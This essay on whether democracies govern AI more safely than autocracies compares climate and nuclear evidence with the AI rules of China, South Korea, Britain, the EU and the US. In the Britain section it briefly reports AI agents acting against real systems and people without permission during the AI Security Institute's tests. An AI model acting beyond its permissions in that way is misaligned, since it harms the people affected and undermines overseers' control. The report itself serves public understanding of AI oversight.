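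Faster permits and deregulation can be justified without appealing to democracy. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes the administration's March 2026 plan as seeking American "dominance" by building data centres quickly and overriding state rules with federal ones. The administration also expects economic benefits, which are reason enough for faster permits. But someone who wants America to lead because it is a democracy cannot easily dismiss as obstacles the voters who restricted data centres or the legislatures that passed AI safety laws.

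### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei takes the democratic premise more seriously in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he proposes an international coalition. It would begin with like-minded democracies and admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would also adopt compatible safety standards, spread AI's economic benefits and defend each other with AI-driven cyberdefence and drones.

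Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Amodei's suggestions include having courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, banning the domestic use of those weapons, and stopping governments from buying personal data in bulk for surveillance. Under these conditions, democracies would have to demonstrate restraint instead of being assumed to have it.

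The United States would not yet fully meet those conditions, because its agencies can still buy Americans' data. The other members could not easily exclude it, since American companies design most of the chips they would share. Those members have some influence, because the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. But Amodei's coalition would leave each country with full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition might have no way to act if its strongest member stopped meeting the standards.

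The United States is building a coalition with a different purpose, Pax Silica, which AInauten describes as a bloc for AI and chip supplies. Its members include the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which can provide money and energy but lack democratic restraints on government.

### How allies have responded

Several American allies are trying to depend less on foreign AI. In February 2025, the European Union announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That September, ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, France's leading AI developer. Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic computing capacity in 2024 and added more than C$900 million in its 2025 budget. In January 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was working with like-minded democracies to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers",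 hyperscalers being the largest cloud companies.

Britain has tried to do both. In January 2025 it promised to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and in September it signed a technology agreement with the United States that brought large American investments. Washington suspended work on the agreement in December because of trade disputes.

Asian governments have also supported their own models. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build a national model, then arranged to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Japan planned about ¥1 trillion of support over five years. Singapore's national AI programme, which had previously used American models, built a new version of its regional language model on Alibaba's Qwen. This open Chinese model handled the region's languages well, which made it more useful for that purpose than a model from a democracy.

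Most of this reflects worry about supply, trade and economic growth, so a fully democratic but protectionist United States would cause many of the same problems. Canada's plan began under Biden, and South Korea wants an AI industry regardless of who governs in Washington. NDTV reports that Trump's trade war alienated many Southeast Asian countries, whose help he needs to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips there. Experts cited by AInauten say partners also cannot predict which American chips and models they will be allowed to use.

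The worry about American democracy is specifically that one person might cut off a service without having to justify it to anyone. In February 2025, Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court, accusing it of illegitimate actions against the United States and Israel. In May, the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court itself, but European politicians cited the case as a reason to use European suppliers. Tariffs can raise the same worry when a president imposes them without clear authority from Congress.

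Domestic data centres and models would protect allies if they lost access to American cloud services, but much less if they lost access to chips, because most of the new centres run on Nvidia chips. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy for middle powers, told 80,000 Hours that countries without frontier models will by default get all of AI's risks and few of its benefits. He advises them to find a stake in the supply chain. That would give them some bargaining power with Washington if their access were threatened, whether by a tariff dispute or by a president whom Congress and the courts had failed to restrain.

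## What comparisons between countries show

The case for democratic leadership in AI depends on democracies handling dangerous technology more carefully than other governments do. Comparing many countries is one way to check this. Democracies promised more than autocracies on climate change but were not clearly better at slowing the growth of emissions. Dictatorships in which one person held most of the power were more likely than other governments to try to build nuclear weapons. Researchers can compare countries' AI laws and opinions about AI, but they have not yet measured whether more democratic countries make AI safer.

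### Why countries are hard to compare

Only a few countries develop advanced models (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), so comparing them reveals little about how democracy affects AI governance. Suppose the United States, China, South Korea and the United Kingdom ranked in the same order on AI governance as on democracy. Four countries can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. Even if the match were not due to chance, the four countries also differ in wealth, size and legal tradition, and nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

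Adding more countries gives more data but changes the question, because most of them only regulate models that foreign companies have built.

Wealth is the best-known confounder, meaning something that is related to both democracy and good governance and can make one look like the cause of the other. Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, a study of climate policy, report a correlation of 0.59 between income and democracy. Let b be the true effect of democracy on the quality of governance, c the effect of income and r the correlation between democracy and income, with everything measured in standard deviations. A study that ignores income will then find

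Apparent effect of democracy = b + c × r

If democracy had no effect and income had an effect of 0.5, the study's estimate of democracy's effect would still be 0.5 × 0.59, or about 0.3.

Researchers can adjust for income, but adjusting for too many factors can hide part of the effect they are trying to measure. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012), a study of nuclear weapons, illustrates this with education and earnings. Education raises earnings partly by getting people into better occupations, so a study that compares only people in the same occupation misses much of its effect. Likewise, if democracy helps a country build competent regulators, a study that compares only countries with equally competent regulators will miss that benefit.

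Governments also differ in how well they can carry out their decisions. *The limits of democracy in tackling climate change* (2020) concludes that democracies tend to have lower carbon emissions only where corruption is low. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, describe a similar problem in Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia. Ghana has competitive elections and Rwanda does not, but both lack the institutions to enforce AI laws.

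Counting AI rules can be misleading, because many of them aren't binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules outside the United States and China on risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the European Union legally required developers to have their general-purpose models evaluated. Almost none of the public bodies that tested models had the power to act on their findings.

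### Climate promises and emissions

Climate change resembles AI safety in that each country bears the burden of its own restraint while everyone shares the benefit, so each government is tempted to leave the effort to others. Bättig and Bernauer studied whether democracies resist that temptation better. They compared 185 countries between 1990 and 2004, and measured governments' promises separately from changes in emissions.

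Their score for promises runs from 0 to 1. It gives equal weight to ratifying the UN climate convention, ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, submitting national reports and paying contributions on time, with extra credit for ratifying early. They measured emissions in three ways, also on scales from 0 to 1, and adjusted for income, trade and other factors. They measured democracy with Freedom House's rating of political rights, reversed so that 7 was the most democratic score.

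| What they measured (higher is better) | Change for each extra point of democracy | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate promises | +0.031 | Yes |
| Low carbon emissions per person | +0.010 | Yes |
| Slow growth in emissions per person | +0.003 | No |
| Emissions and their trend, judged against income | −0.023 | Yes |

Moving from China's level of democracy to Canada's, a difference of six points, raises the score for promises by about 0.19. The same move changes the score for emissions growth by only about 0.015, well within the margin of error. Growth is the fairest test of effort because the level of emissions also reflects conditions in a country before anyone worried about the climate. Bättig and Bernauer conclude that the gap between what countries promised and what they did was especially large in rich and democratic countries.

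A country's climate promises can be a poor guide to its emissions. China scored 0.65 for its promises, slightly above the United States at 0.63, but its greenhouse-gas emissions per person grew by 4.4% a year, compared with 0.1% in the United States. Norway scored 0.83, while its emissions per person rose by 1.8% a year. North Korea had one of the lower scores, but its emissions per person fell by 4.6% a year, which had much more to do with economic collapse than with climate policy.

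Transport may explain part of the gap. Democracy had no clear effect on the growth of emissions from electricity and heat, but more democratic countries did somewhat worse on transport. Bättig and Bernauer suggest that elected governments are reluctant to restrict how people travel. The transport result is only weakly significant, and the data end before the first period in which the Kyoto Protocol limited emissions. Comparing different countries over the same years also cannot show what happens when one country becomes less democratic.

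For AI, the study is a good reason to give countries little credit for signing a declaration and much more for tests, audits and penalties. But AI differs from climate in ways that could make promises either easier or harder to keep. Rules on advanced AI would fall on a few companies, as rules on power stations do, rather than on millions of voters who drive, which should make it easier for a democracy to keep its promises. On the other hand, voters would find a broken promise harder to spot, because officials can calculate emissions from fuel records but have no agreed measure of how dangerous a country's AI is. A government that slows its AI companies may also fear losing military power to a rival, which is a stronger reason to cheat than the price of cleaner electricity.

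### Personalist rule and nuclear weapons

Studies of nuclear weapons long found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to pursue them. Way and Weeks argue that these studies compared the wrong groups. They separate personalist dictatorships from autocracies whose elites can remove the leader, as Weeks also does in research on military disputes. For most of the period they study, they classify regimes using eight questions, such as whether the leader personally controls the security forces. By this measure, China was personalist under Mao Zedong but not under Jiang Zemin.

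Personalist rulers have an unusual motive for building nuclear weapons. They need protection from foreign attack, but a strong army could overthrow them. Nuclear weapons protect them while leaving most of the work to scientists instead of generals. These rulers also have fewer people around them who can object to the expense or to foreign sanctions.

Way and Weeks tested this with data from 1946 to 2009 and two lists of which countries pursued nuclear weapons, and when. On one list, personalist regimes pursued them in 7% of their years in power, compared with 2.1% for all other governments. On the other, the figures were 5.4% and 2.7%. Way and Weeks then adjusted for the number of neighbouring countries, national resources and income, and left out countries with very small economies. They found that the odds of pursuit were about five or six times as high under personalist regimes as under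 other governments.

Personalist regimes might be bad at building bombs and so spend more years trying. Way and Weeks therefore also analysed the starts of programmes separately. In their simplest model, a personalist regime was about 2.5 times as likely as another government to start a programme in a given year. This evidence is weaker because the two lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some estimates miss the usual 5% threshold for significance. These figures come from a 2012 draft, and the version they published in 2014 makes the same argument.

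Research on economic growth also supports separating types of autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* compares democracies with two kinds of autocracy and finds that, whenever autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, personalist regimes account for most of the gap. These regimes rose from 23% of autocracies in 1988 to 40% in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank.

The nuclear evidence implies that people worried about Chinese AI should consider how far other officials can still restrain Xi Jinping, as well as whether China holds elections. The evidence is much weaker for the United States, because a president who faces a passive Congress is very far from a personalist dictator, and the study does not estimate what happens when a democracy loses some of its checks. The study also drops each country once it has nuclear weapons, so the United States, which built the first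 bomb in 1945, never counts as pursuing one.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons because most governments openly want it and companies sell it for ordinary work. Pursuing it does not bring sanctions, and the most capable systems come from a democracy. A closer parallel to pursuing nuclear weapons would be a specific dangerous choice, such as giving AI control of weapons before testing it properly. The motive does apply to AI, because AI could let a ruler depend less on soldiers who might turn against him. But a ruler who fears plots may hesitate to trust his security to software he cannot inspect.

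### China's rules for AI

China's government says it aims to give equal weight to development and security. *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, contrasts this "balanced growth" with simply building more powerful AI. The ranking comes from a Chinese centre's index of AI governance, so it is better evidence of how China presents its policy than of how well the policy works.

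China regulated generative AI quickly. Its internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. They cover services offered to the public in China, but not research or internal use. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The regulator also changed the rules in response to objections. The draft required AI output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, while the final version calls for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

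A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that a developer has to test for, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and the theft of trade secrets. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", such as calls to overthrow the political system. The developer has to train a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of the harmless ones.

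China's later rules deal with problems that democracies also worry about. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, sound and video must carry hidden data identifying the provider, and a visible label if they might mislead people. This makes fraud harder, but it also helps officials trace material they dislike. Rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, followed in July 2026. The draft required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. California's law on companion chatbots, which also deals with suicide, had taken effect six months earlier, so governments can act quickly on this subject without one-party rule.

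China relies mostly on guidance and voluntary commitments to address catastrophic risks, much as the US federal government does. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, voluntarily committed to testing their models and setting up safety teams. A government-backed framework from September 2025 covers the risks of people losing control of AI and criminals using it to make weapons, but it is not binding. According to Anthropic's figures, few leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025.

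China enforces its AI rules where the state cares about the subject. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Nobody independent can check these totals, which do not separate dangerous content from content that was merely unwelcome. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*, which compares China with the European Union and the United States, cites the scholar Wenlong Li on the gap between formal rules and their enforcement, a problem that affects democracies too.

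People in China can sue companies. In 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI service to pay compensation for producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission. A company can also sue an agency over a fine. But China's law on suits against the government does not let anyone ask a court to strike down the regulator's general rules, and the Communist Party supervises the judges. No opposition party can campaign to change the list of forbidden topics.

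Chinese chatbot users have some protections that Americans have only if their state has passed a law. China's rules restrain companies but do little to restrain the government, whose police have bought facial recognition technology after protests. China adopted the rules quickly, partly because a regulator there can issue binding measures without a vote in the legislature. American executive orders can also be quick, but courts can block them.

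### South Korea after martial law

South Korea comes close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one condition and researchers observe the effects. President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law on 3 December 2024 had nothing to do with AI. On 26 December, while Yoon was suspended and awaiting trial by the Constitutional Court, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, with 260 of the 264 members present voting for it. The next day, the Assembly also impeached the acting president.

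His replacement, also an acting president, formally published the Act on 21 January 2025, within a day or so of Donald Trump revoking Joe Biden's executive order on AI. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) cites both events, along with the European Union's withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law, as evidence of how quickly AI regulation was changing. South Korea elected a new president in June 2025, and the Act took effect under his government on 22 January 2026, as scheduled.

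Lawmaking continued mainly because the Assembly had voted down Yoon's decree, which banned the Assembly's activities. The AI bill then had several advantages. A committee had merged 19 proposals into one text and approved it a week before the crisis. Both main parties supported it, and so did Yoon's own ministry of science. The opposition held a majority in the Assembly and could set its timetable without the president.

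South Korea's case therefore supports the claim that a legislature able to defend itself can keep working while the executive is in turmoil, but not the broader claim that democracy produces AI laws. If the martial law decree had held, a military-backed government might still have issued AI rules, as China's regulator did, but without a free vote. The comparison with the United States also suggests that overall democratic quality does not explain lawmaking well. Congress faced no military threat in 2024 but still passed no general AI law, because it lacked the agreement that South Korea's parties had already reached.

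Agreement on South Korea's AI Basic Act was easier because it requires fairly little of companies. They must tell users when a product uses generative AI and manage risks when AI affects matters such as health care, hiring or loans. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must also assess and reduce risks and prepare for accidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean civil-society groups complained that the Act bans no uses of AI and gives too little help to people harmed by AI. The Act also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, so it would offer little protection if a future president used AI to enforce martial law.

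### Britain and the European Union

The United Kingdom has a higher democracy score than the United States and a strong testing body, but it has no frontier AI law. Its AI Security Institute, which began in 2023, tests leading models when developers give it access. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the institute published an account of AI agents acting against real systems and people without permission during its tests, with nineteen such events in ten test runs. Disclosing its own failures gives the public useful information, but the institute cannot order a company to delay a model.

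Britain has no frontier AI law, and gridlock cannot explain why. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, then won a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons, enough to pass nearly any bill it wanted. Ministers chose to wait, partly because they hoped AI would bring investment and economic growth. V-Dem now lists Britain among the countries that are becoming less democratic, but Britain had no frontier AI law when its score was higher either, so the decline does not explain the choice.

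The European Union has gone furthest in writing binding duties for developers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties usually apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of South Korea's threshold. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

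But the Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and the EU then postponed another large part of it. Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were due to apply in August 2026 but now begin in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Supporters of the delay argued that technical standards were not ready and that companies could not comply without them. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, sees the delays as a sign that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Both explanations may be right, but elected governments and an elected parliament made the decision, so voters can at least find out about it and contest it.

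| Jurisdiction | Democracy score (LDI), 2025 | General AI rules | Binding duties for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.74 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Risk management above 10²⁶ operations |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 | None | None |
| United States | 0.57 | None at federal level | State laws, such as California's |
| China | 0.04 | Several sets of binding rules since 2023 | Assessment before public release, mostly about content |
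| European Union | Not rated as a unit | AI Act, with some parts delayed | Evaluation, security and incident reports |

Countries with higher democracy scores do not have more binding law on AI. South Korea and China have binding national rules, while Britain and the United States, whose scores fall between theirs, do not. More and less democratic countries differ instead in who can contest the rules and whether the rules can also be applied to the state, though South Korea's exemption for national security shows that even a healthy democracy may not apply them to the state.

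Strict rules can also spread from one country to another, as they do between American states, so British users may benefit from a European law that Britain never passed. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about how often this happens. A company can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. But many of the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so they may reach users everywhere. If those measures spread, a statistical comparison will underestimate the European law's effect, because the countries without it will look safer too.

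### Studies of regime type and AI policy

Since 2025, a few researchers have looked directly for a connection between democracy and AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) used nationally representative surveys from 47 countries and found that people in more democratic countries accepted and trusted AI less. This may help explain why AI is more popular in emerging economies. The study did not test what governments did. A sceptical public could push a government towards stricter rules, but the American record shows that a popular demand can easily fail to become law.

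McIlvaney (2025) compared V-Dem's electoral index with countries' AI policies, sorted into categories used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The result was inconclusive, but this is weak evidence that no pattern exists because the study is an undergraduate essay with a small sample. Older work by Fernando Filgueiras found that authoritarian countries did better at developing AI, but a country's AI industry can grow even if it is careless.

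A growing number of national rankings compare countries on AI. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) scores 40 countries, and the related *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) rates how ready governments are to deal with AI's dangers. Economy Middle East, a regional news site, reports that Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, came 11th in the safety index. Comparitech's *AI legislation*, a commercial site's ranking of 178 countries, gives Vietnam, a one-party state, the same score as South Korea, 10 out of 14. These examples show that an autocracy can have plans and laws that look good on paper, but not whether officials would enforce those laws against a powerful company or against themselves.

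Other rankings risk counting features of democracy as evidence of good AI governance. The Global Index on Responsible AI rates 135 countries on matters connected with human rights. Democracies would probably do well in such an index, but partly because protecting rights and answering to the public are part of what makes a country democratic. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the index's second edition found that many countries had adopted AI laws and strategies without enough capacity to enforce them.

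*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes a cautious comparison of eight jurisdictions, including China, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It scores policy separately from computing power and economic size, so that a jurisdiction does not score higher just for being wealthy. It also states that the eight cases are not a representative sample.

None of these studies measures safety outcomes, such as dangerous AI accidents, misuse or the reliability of models. So there is no direct statistical evidence yet on whether democracy makes AI safer.

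Freer countries usually report a larger share of their AI accidents, so counting accidents would not settle the question. Suppose the public learns of 80 of a democracy's 100 serious AI incidents, but only 40 of an autocracy's 200. The recorded count would be twice as high in the democracy, although the autocracy had twice as many incidents. Reported COVID-19 deaths were misleading in the same way until researchers compared them with excess deaths. The AI Incident Database, which Schwab and colleagues cite, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but there is no equivalent of excess deaths for estimating how many it missed.

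Independent testers could avoid some of this problem by running the same safety tests on models from different countries, because the results would not depend on what governments or newspapers disclosed. Differences in the results would still be hard to attribute to political systems, since nearly all the most capable models come from two countries, the United States and China.
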